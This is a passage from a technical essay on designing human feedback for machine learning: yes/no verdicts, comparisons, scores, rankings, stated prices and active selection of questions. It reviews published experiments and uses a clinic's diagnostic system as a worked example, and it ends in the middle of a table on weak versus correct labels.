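The third column is surprising at first because the network had nearly three times as many fully labelled CIFAR100 images as the one it was compared with, yet did slightly worse. It had 28,300, made up of its original 3,000 and the 25,300 it guessed correctly. Hu and colleagues explain that the correct guesses were mostly on easy images, which the network could already classify. A "yes" on such an image confirms what the network would have predicted anyway. When they instead asked about the images it classified with the least confidence, it made only 18,000 correct guesses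 but reached 74.96% accuracy, although the same choice lowered accuracy by three points on the harder Mini-ImageNet.

The improvement came from the "no" answers. Hu and colleagues trained two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The teacher is a running average of past versions of the student, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions, which requires no labels. But both can settle on the same wrong class. After a "no", they set the teacher's score for the rejected class to zero, so the student stops learning that mistake. This added 4.4 to 5.9 points of accuracy. A "no" rules out only one class in 100 or 1,000, but it is the class the network rated most likely, so the answer is far more informative than a "no" to a random guess.

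The 47,000 answers in the experiment came from the dataset's answer key, so none of them was wrong. The people Hu and colleagues tested gave wrong answers 7.7% of the time. On Mini-ImageNet, about 26% of the guesses were right. If people had that 7.7% error rate on both correct and incorrect guesses, 19% of their "yes" replies would attach the wrong label to an image. Hu and colleagues didn't test how much such errors would reduce the gain.

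In a follow-up, *One-Bit Active Query With Contrastive Pairs* (2022), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues combine the same yes/no question with contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent similar images alike and different images differently. They argue that right/wrong verdicts suit this kind of training.

### Seconds per answer

The three people in Hu and colleagues' timing test took an average of 2.72 seconds to judge whether an ImageNet label was right. For a full label, Hu and colleagues cite about one minute from an earlier study. By these figures, a full label takes about 22 times as long as a yes/no verdict, but it carries only about 10 bits (log2 1,000), compared with at most one bit for a verdict.

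The gap arises because log2 1,000 measures the information in a label, not the effort of finding it. Someone who supplies the full label must remember or search through a thousand categories, including many they hardly know. When the network suggests a class, the person only has to compare that one category with the picture.

At these speeds, the 128,000 full ImageNet labels would take about 2,130 hours. The mixture of 30,000 full labels and 977,000 yes/no answers would take about 1,240 hours and produced a more accurate network. The comparison by bits therefore understates the time saved. Errors reduce the advantage. At the 0.61 bits per answer worked out earlier, the labellers supplied 0.22 bits per second, while a full label gives at most 10 bits in 60 seconds, or 0.17 bits per second.

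A test with three labellers and 100 images is enough to show that a yes/no answer takes seconds rather than a minute. Even if yes/no answers took twice as long as measured, a full label would still take 11 times as long. The test can't show how much labellers differ, whether people stay as fast and accurate after several hours, or how they would do on another kind of task. It also used equal numbers of right and wrong labels, all from a fully trained network, and a weaker network might make cruder mistakes that are easier to spot. The times for yes/no answers and full labels come from different studies, so some of the gap may be due to differences in the people or the tools. These results don't transfer to the clinic, where a specialist may have to read most of the record before giving either kind of answer.

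### Why a good starting model changes the exchange rate

The theorists' factor of K is compatible with Hu and colleagues' gains. If each guess is right with probability p, it takes 1/p verdicts on average to get a "yes", which gives the full label. For a blind guess among K classes, p is 1/K, so each full label takes K verdicts on average. In the guessing game, the learner can do little better than guess blindly, because nothing it learns about one item helps with the next. Photographs of the same class resemble each other, so a few thousand labels let the network guess the rest quite well. It needed an average of 1.9 verdicts per "yes" on CIFAR100, 2.1 on ImageNet and 3.9 on Mini-ImageNet. Blind guessing would have needed 100 on the two smaller datasets and 1,000 on ImageNet.

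Those are the rates for obtaining a label, and many of the labels were on easy images. The budgets are a better guide to how many answers replace a label in training. Hu and colleagues replaced 7,000 full labels with 47,000 answers on the smaller datasets, or 6.7 answers per label, and used about 10 per label on ImageNet. Accuracy rose each time, so the break-even number must have been lower, at least with answers that were never wrong.

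The advantage disappears when the starting model is poor. When Hu and colleagues provided only 10 full labels per class at the start, accuracy fell to 65% on CIFAR100, 35% on Mini-ImageNet and 55% on ImageNet, all worse than with full labels alone. The two smaller datasets had too few images to spend the whole budget on single questions. Hu and colleagues recommend spending roughly 30% to 50% of the budget on full labels.

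The clinic faces the opposite problem. If its system is right 90% of the time, a "yes" costs only 1.1 verdicts, but nearly all of them confirm diagnoses the system already gets right. The other 10% have more to teach it, and the clinic can get the most from them by paying for a full label whenever the specialist says "no". *Beyond Active Learning* (2023) gives the cost of this arrangement as

(cost of verifying a correct suggestion × number of correct suggestions) + (cost of correcting a wrong one × number of wrong ones)

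Checking every guess and finding the label after each "no" would take about 34 seconds per image instead of 60, based on Hu and colleagues' timings and the network's 49% success rate on ImageNet, and the hard images would get full labels too. At the clinic, a specialist with a 10% error rate would send 180 diagnoses for a full work-up instead of all 1,000, but would also mark 10 wrong diagnoses "yes", and these would go into the training data as correct.

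## Choosing between yes/no answers, comparisons, scores and rankings

A classifier's answer is either the right class or not, so a right/wrong verdict can be enough to judge it. But one explanation written by the clinic's system can be slightly or vastly better than another. The clinic could still ask a specialist whether an explanation is acceptable, or it could ask for a score, a choice between two explanations, or a ranking of several.

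### What a longer scale adds

Scores can carry more information because they have more possible values. A score from 1 to 5 can carry up to 2.3 bits and a score from 0 to 100 up to 6.7, while a yes/no answer or a choice between two explanations can carry at most one. Scores also provide comparisons, so once a specialist has scored 20 explanations, the clinic can put all 190 pairs in order without asking for more judgements.

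In practice, people can't make use of most of the steps on a long scale. Suppose the quality of the explanations varies with standard deviation s, and a specialist's impression of each one is off by a random error with standard deviation σ. If both follow a bell curve, a score that reports the impression exactly carries

½ log2(1 + s²/σ²) bits

about the quality. If the errors are as large as the variation in quality, that is 0.5 bits. If the same specialist said only whether each explanation seemed better than average, the answer would carry 0.28 bits. So a score from 0 to 100 would tell the clinic less than yes/no answers about two different explanations. For a more discerning specialist, whose errors are a third as large as the variation, a score carries 1.7 bits and a yes/no answer 0.7. Long scales are therefore worth most when the people using them can judge finely.

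Scores also have to mean the same thing from one person to the next. If one specialist gives an explanation a 4 and another gives a different explanation a 3, the clinic can't tell whether the first explanation is better or the second specialist is stricter. Yes/no answers have the same weakness, since specialists can disagree about how good an explanation must be to count as acceptable. Comparisons avoid this problem, because someone who marks everything a point too low still prefers the same explanation.

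### Seven tasks that people either compared or scored

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, ran seven experiments with 100 participants each on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They randomly assigned some participants to give a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities, and the others to see the items in pairs and pick the one with the larger number. They then turned the scores into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items each participant had given the higher number.

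The researchers knew the correct numbers for five tasks, so they could count errors. Search results and advertising taglines have no correct score, so for those they counted how often participants disagreed with one another.

| Task | Error when comparing | Error when scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
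| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Spelling mistakes in a paragraph | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results (disagreement) | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Quality of taglines (disagreement) | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |

People made fewer errors comparing items than scoring them in all five tasks that had correct answers, and they disagreed less when comparing in the other two. The gap was widest for city distances, where a direct comparison gave about 0.34 bits of information on which distance was longer and the order of two scores gave about 0.005 bits.

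Shah and colleagues compared only scores from the same participant, so any consistent strictness or generosity cancels out and can't explain the extra errors. Those errors must have come from putting a number on each item.

This can be true even though anyone can turn scores into comparisons and processing can't add information (the data-processing inequality). The inequality would apply only if people compared two items by first scoring both in their heads, and Shah and colleagues conclude that they don't.

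Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, tested that conclusion on six of the seven tasks. They pooled the direct comparisons with those derived from scores, then repeatedly split the pool at random into two groups. The random groups differed as much as the original two only about 3 times in 1,000, so the two methods do produce different patterns of answers.

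Comparing took less time than scoring in every task in the table, but it also required fewer answers. Rastogi and colleagues count 2,017 direct comparisons and 1,671 derived from scores, for 74 items across six tasks with 100 participants each. Dividing the combined total by 100 gives about 37 comparisons for 74 items, so apparently each item appeared in only one pair, and the people who compared gave half as many answers as those who scored.

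One comparison took much less time than one score for city distances (10.5 seconds against 19) and spelling mistakes (36 seconds against 66). The times were nearly equal for ages and piano notes, and a comparison took longer for search results and taglines. In these experiments, the evidence that comparisons are more accurate than scores is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are faster.

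### How much less noisy a comparison has to be

A comparison can be more accurate than a score but give the clinic less information, because it doesn't show how far apart the two items are. Shah and colleagues worked out when the greater accuracy makes up for the missing information.

Suppose the clinic has d explanations and can pay for n answers. Each score equals the explanation's true quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_c (c for cardinal). A specialist who compares two explanations perceives the true difference in quality plus a random error with standard deviation σ_o (o for ordinal) and picks whichever seems better. The clinic wants to estimate the quality of every explanation with the least squared error.

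If it asks for scores, each explanation gets n/d of them, and their average has an expected squared error of

dσ_c² / n

If it asks for comparisons instead and spreads them evenly over all pairs, Shah and colleagues prove that the best possible method has a worst-case error per explanation between

0.0008κ × dσ_o² / n and (5/κ²) × dσ_o² / n

Here κ approaches its maximum of 0.25 when the differences in quality between explanations are small compared with the errors, and it falls towards zero as those differences grow. The formula is κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) × (1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)), where B is the furthest any quality can be from the average and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x.

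When the clinic compares the two methods, the number of explanations and the number of answers cancel, so only the noise matters. Comparing is certain to win if σ_c, the noise in scores, is more than √5/κ times σ_o, the noise in comparisons. Even at the most favourable value of κ, scores have to be about nine times as noisy as comparisons. Scoring is certain to win only if comparisons are at least 70 times as noisy as scores. Nearly every real task will fall between those limits, where the theorem doesn't settle which method is better. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are loose when the qualities are far apart.

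A standard large-sample calculation gives a more usable threshold for one case, in which the clinic has many explanations of nearly equal quality. The error from comparisons is then about 0.79 × dσ_o²/n, so comparing wins if

σ_o < 1.13σ_c

If a specialist compared two explanations by scoring each in her head, with a separate error each time, σ_o would be 1.41σ_c, and the clinic would do better to ask for the scores. Comparing is better only if it removes more than a third of that error variance. If a comparison also takes twice as long as a score, because the specialist has two explanations to read, comparing is better only if σ_o is below 0.8σ_c. The clinic can avoid most of the extra reading by asking about two explanations for the same patient, since the specialist then reads only one record.

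When explanations differ greatly in quality, comparisons tell the clinic less, because everyone can predict the result.

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) later proved in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that the two kinds of error grow at the same rate for a wider family of models, which includes the Bradley–Terry formula used in reward models. The clinic can therefore run a small pilot in which it collects some scores and some comparisons on cases where it already knows the truth, estimates the noise in each, and then uses the better method for the rest. If the noise and the range of quality stay the same, the method that is more accurate on 50 explanations should also be more accurate on 5,000.

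The error also depends on which pairs the clinic compares. For a fixed number of comparisons, the total squared error grows with the square of the number of explanations if the clinic compares all pairs or compares each explanation with one common reference. If it arranges the explanations in a chain and compares only neighbours, the worst-case error grows at least as fast as the cube of that number. If no comparison connects two groups of explanations, the clinic can't tell which group is better, however many answers it collects.

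### Asking for more in each question

Questions about several items at once fall between a single comparison and a score. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared three ways to train a classifier to tell whether a word has a positive or negative connotation.

- Label: is this word positive or negative?
- Selection: which word in this list is the most positive (or the most negative), and is that word itself positive or negative?
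- Ranking: put these words in order, and mark where the positive ones end.

With four words, a selection has 4 × 2 = 8 possible replies and can carry up to 3 bits. A ranking has 24 possible orders and 5 places for the mark, which makes 120 possible replies, or up to 6.9 bits. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues list 4.3 bits for the ranking in their summary table without explaining the figure, although the formula beside it gives 6.9.

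More bits per question are worth paying for only if the questions don't take too long. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues therefore choose the question with the highest information rate:

information rate = (mutual information between the reply and the classifier) / (expected cost of the reply)

The table gives the total time in seconds, which is the number of questions the classifier needed to reach 75% accuracy multiplied by the estimated time per question.

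| Question | Most bits per reply | Questions needed | Seconds per question | Total time | Most bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label one word | 1 | 1,310 | 4.37 | 95 minutes | 0.23 |
| Select from four | 3 | 468 | 6.5 | 51 minutes | 0.46 |
| Rank four | 6.9 | 191 | 17.3 | 55 minutes | 0.40 |

Ranking reduces the number of questions almost sevenfold but the time by less than half, because each ranking also labels four words. The 191 rankings contain 764 labels and take about 4.3 seconds per word, almost exactly the time allowed for a single label. The order of the words let the classifier work with 42% fewer labelled words, which accounts for the entire time saving.

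The saving also rests on a number that nobody measured. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues timed people on lists of two to eight words, but they never timed anyone simply labelling a word. They fitted a straight line to the times for each kind of question:

selection: 4.01 + 0.63 seconds per word

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41 seconds per word

For a single word, these lines give 4.64 and 4.09 seconds. The figure is probably their average, 4.37, though the paper doesn't derive it. If people could label a word in less than 2.3 seconds, plain labels would be the fastest of the three methods. That is plausible, since the people in Hu and colleagues' test took only slightly longer, 2.72 seconds, to check an image label. At that speed, the 1,310 labels would take 59 minutes.

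The classifier learned from a simulated annotator rather than from people. For each word, the simulation drew a score from a bell curve based on earlier crowdsourced ratings, then labelled, selected or ranked the words by those scores. Real people, unlike the simulation, can lose their place in a list. The timing study had 101 participants, and the researchers discarded the answers of anyone who failed a check on an obvious pair of words, such as "amazing" and "rejection". They kept 83 people's answers for selection but only 63 people's for ranking. If all 101 answered both kinds of question, 18% failed a check when selecting and 38% when ranking. The simulation doesn't account for people making more mistakes on the harder question.

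The best list length depends on whether people are asked to select a word or rank them all. For selections, Martín-Urcelay and colleagues estimated that the information rate was highest with three words. Choosing from ten words gave the classifier more information per question than choosing from three, but less per second. For rankings, the estimated rate kept rising up to ten words, the longest list they considered, although their participants had ranked no more than eight. They estimated that the best question, ranking ten words, cut the time needed by more than 57%. With a different set of response times, the best question was a selection from only two words, so a developer can't assume that ranking ten words will be best with another interface.

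They also simulated a task with more than 20,000 landscape photographs, in which the classifier had to learn which ones people found attractive. Rankings of four photographs reached 63% accuracy with 84% fewer questions than labels needed. They didn't time anyone on this task, so the saving in time is unknown.

The clinic's explanations take far longer to read than a word or a photograph. That could make rankings more attractive, because a specialist who has already read a patient's record can rank four explanations of it without rereading the record. But the specialist has to keep all four in mind. Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask people about no more than seven options at once, and that limit may well be lower for long texts.

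### What order alone cannot show

People usually compare two of a language model's answers to the same request. These comparisons don't connect answers across different requests, so they don't show which requests matter most. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no training method can make up for this, however many comparisons it uses.

The proof needs only two requests. Suppose systems A and B give the same answers for all but two patients. A's explanation is better for patient 1, and B's is better for patient 2. Two clinics could agree on both of those judgements but disagree about how much each patient's explanation matters.

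| | Value of A's advantage on patient 1 | Value of B's advantage on patient 2 | Better system overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic 1 | 100 | 1 | A |
| Clinic 2 | 1 | 100 | B |

1. Asked about patient 1, both clinics prefer A's explanation. Asked about patient 2, both prefer B's.
2. Their comparison data are therefore identical.
3. A method that uses nothing else has to pick the same system for both clinics.
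4. If it picks A, it is wrong for clinic 2. If it picks B, it is wrong for clinic 1.

More comparisons don't help, because the two clinics would keep giving the same replies. Picking a system at random doesn't help either, since each clinic would then get the wrong one half the time.

The proof shows that comparisons can't find the best system for every possible set of values, not that they usually fail. If one system is better for every patient, comparisons are enough to choose it, and if all the improvements matter equally, the clinic can count wins. Comparisons can fail when a system can improve on some requests only by getting worse on others.

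Whitfill and Slocum checked whether that happens in practice. They followed 100 test examples through training with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model. The average error fell, but 27% of the examples finished with a higher error than they started with. Training improved the model on some requests while making it worse on others, and the comparisons contained no information about which of these trade-offs were worth making.

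Scores from 1 to 5 would put answers to different requests on one scale, but that would solve the problem only if every step were worth the same. Whitfill and Slocum point out that an answer rated 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as an answer rated 1. At the clinic, moving from 1 to 2 might mean removing a dangerous error, while moving from 4 to 5 might mean improving the wording.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

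Whitfill and Slocum's solution was to have labellers pick the better of two answers to a request and state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Money is a familiar scale with equal steps. Five labellers judged more than 25,000 pairs of answers this way. They reported that naming a price made each judgement take only about 6% to 10% longer.

The prices were hypothetical. Some labellers instead stated how many times more valuable each improvement was than a reference improvement. To put everyone on one scale, Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's values by their standard deviation. That is reasonable if all the labellers saw equally important requests. If one labeller got most of the medical questions, the division would make those questions look less important than they were.

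On a small set of shared examples, the labellers' answers matched about 67% of the time. If a match means picking the same answer, the formula from the earlier section implies that each labeller was wrong about 21% of the time, so even the order was quite noisy.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether the prices contain information that comparisons don't. They trained one model on the prices and another on the order alone, then used both to predict prices for new pairs. The model trained on prices had 56% less squared error than the other. This is good evidence that the prices aren't just noise, though a model trained on prices should be better at predicting them.

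They also argue that the prices contradict the Bradley–Terry formula, since their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than the formula implies. This argument is weaker because the formula describes how often people would choose each answer if they repeated the same comparison, not how the gaps between answers vary from one request to another.

In their most direct experiment, labellers looked at two systems that differed on three requests. They gave a preference and a price for each request and then said which system they preferred overall. In effect, this tests whether adding up a person's prices predicts their overall choice better than comparisons do. Training on prices favoured the preferred system in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for comparisons. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, but in those the prices were right 92% of the time and the comparisons 33%.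 (Whitfill and Slocum counted either choice as right if the labeller had no preference.)

So order alone was usually enough, even though the experiment was designed to find cases where it wasn't. The size of the gap is also somewhat uncertain, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded this one after it gave promising results.

They then trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, on simulated judgements, using an existing reward model to supply the exact gap in quality between each pair of answers. Training on the gaps produced a 50% higher average reward than training only on which answer was better, and it had got further after 2,000 steps than the other method had after 14,000. These results show a best-case scenario for cardinal feedback, because real people can't state the gaps without error.

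With the real prices, the results were much closer.

| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the better answer differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, where the better answer differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 3.8% | 5.9% |

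The model trained on prices did better on the pairs that people cared about and worse on style, a trade-off the prices were meant to encourage. But both models were close to chance across all pairs and below 50% on substance.

The results also depended on a setting that limits how far training can change the model. With a looser limit, the model trained on prices favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time and the model trained on order 50%. With a tighter limit, both fell to 34%. Prices never did worse than order on this measure, but changing the limit shifted the results by far more than most of the differences in the table. The experiment supports collecting the strength of preferences when that takes only a few extra seconds, but not when it takes much more time or money.

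### Recovering strength from simpler answers

A single yes/no question would be enough to tell the two clinics in the example apart: "Would you accept the worse explanation for patient 2 to get the better one for patient 1?" Clinic 1 would say yes and clinic 2 would say no. The proof applies only to comparisons within a single request, so it doesn't cover this question, which compares across both. Whitfill and Slocum used such a question when they asked labellers which system they preferred overall. They doubt this can work for whole language models, since a person might need weeks to decide between two of them.

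Yes/no questions can also measure the size of an improvement if the price varies. Suppose no improvement is worth more than $100, and each time the clinic picks a price at random between $0 and $100 and asks "would you pay this much for the better explanation?" A specialist who values an improvement at $80 says yes to 80% of the prices, and one who values it at $5 says yes to 5%. Therefore

average value = $100 × share of "yes" replies

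The clinic needs only one answer about each improvement to estimate the average value of a group of them. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is at most $1.58. To find the value of a single improvement, the clinic can instead ask about $50 first and halve the remaining range after each reply, which narrows the value to within a dollar after seven answers. Both methods assume that specialists answer honestly and that the prices don't influence what they think the improvement is worth.

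Developers who have only ordinary comparisons can try to infer how strongly people prefer an answer from how often they choose it. The Bradley–Terry formula converts that frequency into a gap in quality. Whitfill and Slocum object that most datasets contain only one comparison of any given pair, so developers can't measure that pair's frequency directly. A reward model can still estimate it by pooling similar pairs.

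The result still depends on the assumed pattern of errors. If people choose one output 99.9% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula makes the gap between the two outputs 6.9 times as large as it would be for a 73% choice. If the errors follow a bell curve instead, as in the model Shah and colleagues used in 2014, the gap is 5 times as large. The two models fit everyday choices about equally well and differ most for near-unanimous ones. Developers would need thousands of comparisons there to get enough dissenting votes to tell which model fits better.

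Whitfill and Slocum's better objection is that a difference can be obvious without being important. Nearly everyone would choose correct medical advice over dangerous advice, and nearly everyone would also choose an answer without a spelling mistake over an otherwise identical one with it. The choice frequencies are almost the same, so the formula gives the two improvements almost the same value. Even if the assumed pattern of errors is exactly right, the frequencies measure how reliably people notice a difference and agree about it. They measure importance only if the important differences are also the ones people notice most reliably.

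Response times are also an imperfect guide to how much better one answer is than another. People tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better, so a quick choice may indicate a large gap. But people would also quickly spot a minor difference such as a spelling mistake, and a slow choice may only mean that the answers were long.

In practice, the link between difficulty and time can also be hard to detect. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues compared response times for questions their algorithm picked near the start of learning with response times for those it picked after about 200 and 1,000 questions. They expected the later questions to be harder, but found no difference in response times after adjusting for list length. Recording response times takes no extra work, so developers may as well keep them, but they are a poor substitute for asking how much an improvement matters.

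### Which question suits which need

The table applies these results to the clinic. Its last column shows when the clinic should ask something else.

| What the clinic needs | What to ask | When to ask something else |
|---|---|---|
| The share of explanations that are acceptable | A yes/no question about a random sample, with a written standard for "acceptable" | Ask for scores if the specialists can judge finely and the standard might change later |
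| The better of two explanations for one patient | A comparison | Add a yes/no question about the winner if both might be wrong |
| The order of many explanations | Comparisons of each explanation with a common reference | Ask for scores if a pilot finds that comparisons aren't much less noisy |
| The best of several explanations for one patient | A selection from three or four | Ask for a ranking if the clinic will use the whole order |
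| A classifier for short, simple items | A selection from about three, or a ranking | Ask for plain labels if people can give one in two seconds or so |
| Which faults to fix first, across different patients | A comparison, plus a price or a strength | Ask yes/no questions at varied prices if specialists find it hard to name one |

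## Spending a fixed labelling budget

Suppose the clinic has settled on its question but can afford only 100 specialist verdicts on its 1,000 cases. It still has to decide which 100 cases to ask about and who should answer. The same money might buy 1,000 verdicts from trainee doctors, one for every case, though more of them would be wrong.

### Which cases to ask about

The simplest rule is uncertainty sampling, which means labelling the items for which the model's predictions are least certain. For a yes/no question, those are the items with a predicted probability closest to 50%. This avoids paying for labels that are easy to predict. But a prediction can be uncertain either because the model hasn't learned enough yet or because people disagree about the item. If people disagree, another label improves the model very little.

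Selection by mutual information separates the two. In the version that *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced, the developers keep several plausible versions of the model and ask the question on which those versions disagree most. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) applies the same score to comparisons:

score = H(average prediction) − average of H(each version's prediction)

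The first term is the total uncertainty about the reply. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the developers knew which version was right. The difference is how much they can expect to learn about the model from the reply.

Suppose the clinic is training a reward model on comparisons, and two versions of it fit the specialists' answers so far equally well. Under version 1, specialists prefer explanations that include every test result, while under version 2 they prefer short ones. The clinic can ask them about one of three pairs of explanations.

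| Pair of explanations | Chance of choosing the first, version 1 | Chance of choosing the first, version 2 | Uncertainty about the reply | Uncertainty left if the version were known | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: same facts, different wording | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B: long and complete, or short | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| C: slightly longer with the key test, or without it | 95% | 60% | 0.77 bits | 0.63 bits | 0.14 bits |

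Uncertainty sampling ranks A and B equally and puts C last. Mutual information puts B first and A last, because both versions predict that specialists will split evenly on A, so no reply could favour either version. But this score depends on which versions are listed. If specialists care most about wording and neither version allows for that, pair A scores zero even though it is worth asking about.

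Asking many questions at once can also waste money on overlapping replies. *BatchBALD* (2019) explains that the method was meant for choosing one item and retraining immediately. Retraining a neural network takes too long for that, so developers usually take a batch of the highest-scoring items. Choosing items by their individual scores ignores any overlap between the replies, so the clinic could pay for 20 pairs much like B.

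### Asking only what could change the choice

A reply can improve the reward model without changing what the system should do. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the person's opinion of cherries and pears can't affect the choice. The robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn, two questions instead of four.

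Their method repeats these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that fit the replies so far, and find a good policy (a rule for choosing actions) for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
4. Update the reward model with the answer.

Lindner and colleagues tested this on two simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. After 20 questions to a simulated expert, robots trained with the new method fell short of the best achievable reward by 2.4 and 2.2 points. The shortfalls were 11.8 and 15 points when questions were chosen at random. Choosing questions for their information about the reward as a whole did no better, at 13.3 and 17.2. The new method learned the parts of the reward that mattered for the choice, though not necessarily a more accurate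 reward model overall.

It also needed about 40 hours of computing, compared with two or three for the alternatives. On a set of harder tasks with 1,400 simulated comparisons, it did better on average but worse than random selection on a few of the tasks. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model learned this way may not work well in a new setting, because the questions were chosen to inform one decision.

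The clinic can apply this idea without the formal method. If it is choosing between two versions of its system that give different diagnoses for only 80 patients, it should ask about those 80. The other 920 can't affect which version is more accurate, though they would matter if the clinic also wanted to know whether either version is good enough to use.

### One question about many cases

Another way to save money is to ask about several items at once. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues guess the labels of a group of items and ask whether all the guesses are right. Their method chooses the size of the group, up to eight items, by estimating how far each possible question would narrow down the remaining labels. After a "no", it drops the item with the least certain guess and asks about the rest. If the answer is then "yes", the dropped guess was wrong, so when there are only two possible labels,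 the dropped item must have the other one.

Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues tried this on four sets of images with two possible labels each. The table shows their best result for each set.

| Images | Model making the guesses | Questions needed for 2,500 labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | Pretrained, right 67% of the time | 1,932 | 23% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Pretrained, right 93% of the time | 348 | 86% |
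| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Learned during labelling | 699 | 72% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | Learned during labelling | 626 | 75% |

The savings depend on having many easy items. On the house numbers, the first 2,500 labels took 348 questions, or about seven labels per question. The remaining 3,500 took more than 1,800 questions, or about two labels per question. The model's probabilities also have to be realistic, because an overconfident model proposes groups that are too large and gets a "no" too often. Marchesoni-Acland and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is why progress on the handwritten digits slowed abruptly once the easy images ran out.

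These savings are in the number of answers, so even the 86% reduction would save little time on patient records, where labellers spend most of their time reading.

The same experiments show that favouring hard cases can waste questions. One variant could ask about either a group of easy images or the single image whose label was least certain. On CIFAR10 it asked about one image at a time for all 2,500 labels and saved no questions. On the house numbers it needed 1,262 questions instead of 348. A yes/no question with even odds is expected to give a full bit of information, so the variant kept choosing those questions and put off the easy groups, which would have settled several labels at once.

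### Questions about groups of classes

A question can also cover several classes for one item, but people struggle with arbitrary sets of classes. *Active Learning with Partial Feedback* (Hu, Lipton and colleagues, 2018) therefore uses groups people already know, taken from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy. For example, "Is it an animal?" covers many classes but is easy to answer.

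In one method, the system can follow each yes/no answer by requesting another about the same image, or it can leave the image partly labelled and move on. Training on a partial label pushes the total probability the network gives to the remaining possible classes towards 100%. If the network already gives a total of 100% to the different kinds of dog, the label "dog" therefore doesn't change it.

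Their largest test used Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The ranges in the table cover different scoring rules.

| How the learner chose | Accuracy after 30% of the budget | Questions needed to label every image |
|---|---|---|
| Random images, with questions that ignore the network's predictions | 31.0% | 827,000 |
| The most uncertain images, with the same questions | 30.3–31.3% | 827,000 |
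| Random images, with questions based on the network's predictions | 33.6–35.3% | 530,000–545,000 |
| Both images and questions based on the predictions | 35.1–39.1% | 482,000–575,000 |

Uncertainty sampling was no better than picking images at random. Asking better questions cut the number of questions needed by up to 36%, and choosing the images as well raised the saving to only 42%. Improving the questions is therefore the better first step when the aim is to label a whole dataset. The choice of images mattered more for accuracy on a small budget.

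The most accurate learner favoured questions that would leave the fewest classes still possible, so it tended to choose easy images. The network learned less from each one than it would have from a hard image, but easy images took fewer questions to label. In the one-bit supervision experiments described earlier, asking about the least certain images helped on one dataset and hurt on another.

Favouring easy images can waste labels too. When Hu, Lipton and colleagues turned every picture in two of the ten CIFAR10 classes plain white or plain black, the same rule chose those pictures first. With a rule based on expected information, the model learned the two trivial classes quickly and labelling shifted to other pictures. At the clinic, a rule that prefers easy cases could spend the whole budget on ordinary chest infections.

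### Weak labels and strong models

A model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels can sometimes outperform that supervisor, a finding called weak-to-strong generalization. For example, a system trained on the verdicts of trainee doctors might make fewer mistakes than the trainees. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024, first released in 2023), Burns and colleagues used a small model as a stand-in for a fallible human supervisor and trained a much stronger model on its labels. According to OpenAI's post about the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 correctly solved some hard problems that the supervisor had got wrong.

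This is possible because the strong model already learned much about the task in its original training, so the labels mainly have to show it which of its abilities to use. But simple training on weak labels recovered much less than the strong model's full ability. Burns and colleagues got close to GPT-3.5's performance only after adding a term to the training objective that encourages the strong model to be confident in its own answers.

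*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, finds that the weak supervisor must do well on new cases and its confidence must match its accuracy. Training must also stop before the strong model starts to copy the supervisor's mistakes.

### Dividing money between cheap and careful labels

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose considered spending part of the budget on a few better labels, which Burns and colleagues had not. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and of a weak label at $0.10. The dollar is only a unit, so a budget of $257 is enough for 257 correct labels, whatever those really cost.

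A small language model, Qwen-1.5 0.5B, supplied the weak labels. A larger one, Llama-3 8B, trained first on weak labels and then on correct labels for different examples. The tasks were yes/no questions about whether a proposed answer was right, so guessing would score 50%. The results are averages over three tasks. The last column converts each share of weak labels into approximate label counts.

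| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | What the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | All | 60% | 170 weak |
| $65 | All | 70% | 650 weak |
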